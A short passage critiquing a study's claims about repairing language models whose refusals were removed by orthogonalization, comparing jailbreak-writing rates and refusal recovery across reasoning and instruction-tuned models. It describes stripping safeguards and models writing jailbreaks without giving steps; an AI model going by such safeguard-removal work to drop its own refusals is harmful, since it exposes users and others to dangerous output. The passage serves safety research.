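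The published numbers don't clearly support Halloran's claim that the improvement in jailbreak writing is especially strong in reasoning models. The success rate fell by 32.2% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 24.4% for the distilled Llama model, less than either version of the average. Both models ended up below their original success rates, which is a better argument for the repair.

The refusal results are also difficult to compare between reasoning and instruction-tuned models. The distilled Qwen model refused more requests after the repair than it had originally, but it had originally refused fewer than half. Orthogonalization had removed few refusals from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, so there was little to restore. The instruction-tuned models had lost far more refusals, and none regained all of them.

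A drop in jailbreak writing by a reasoning model may not reflect improved safety. Twist and colleagues found that other harmless data taught models to skip their chain of thought. If the instruction data had the same effect on the repaired models, they would be less dangerous partly because they had become less capable.
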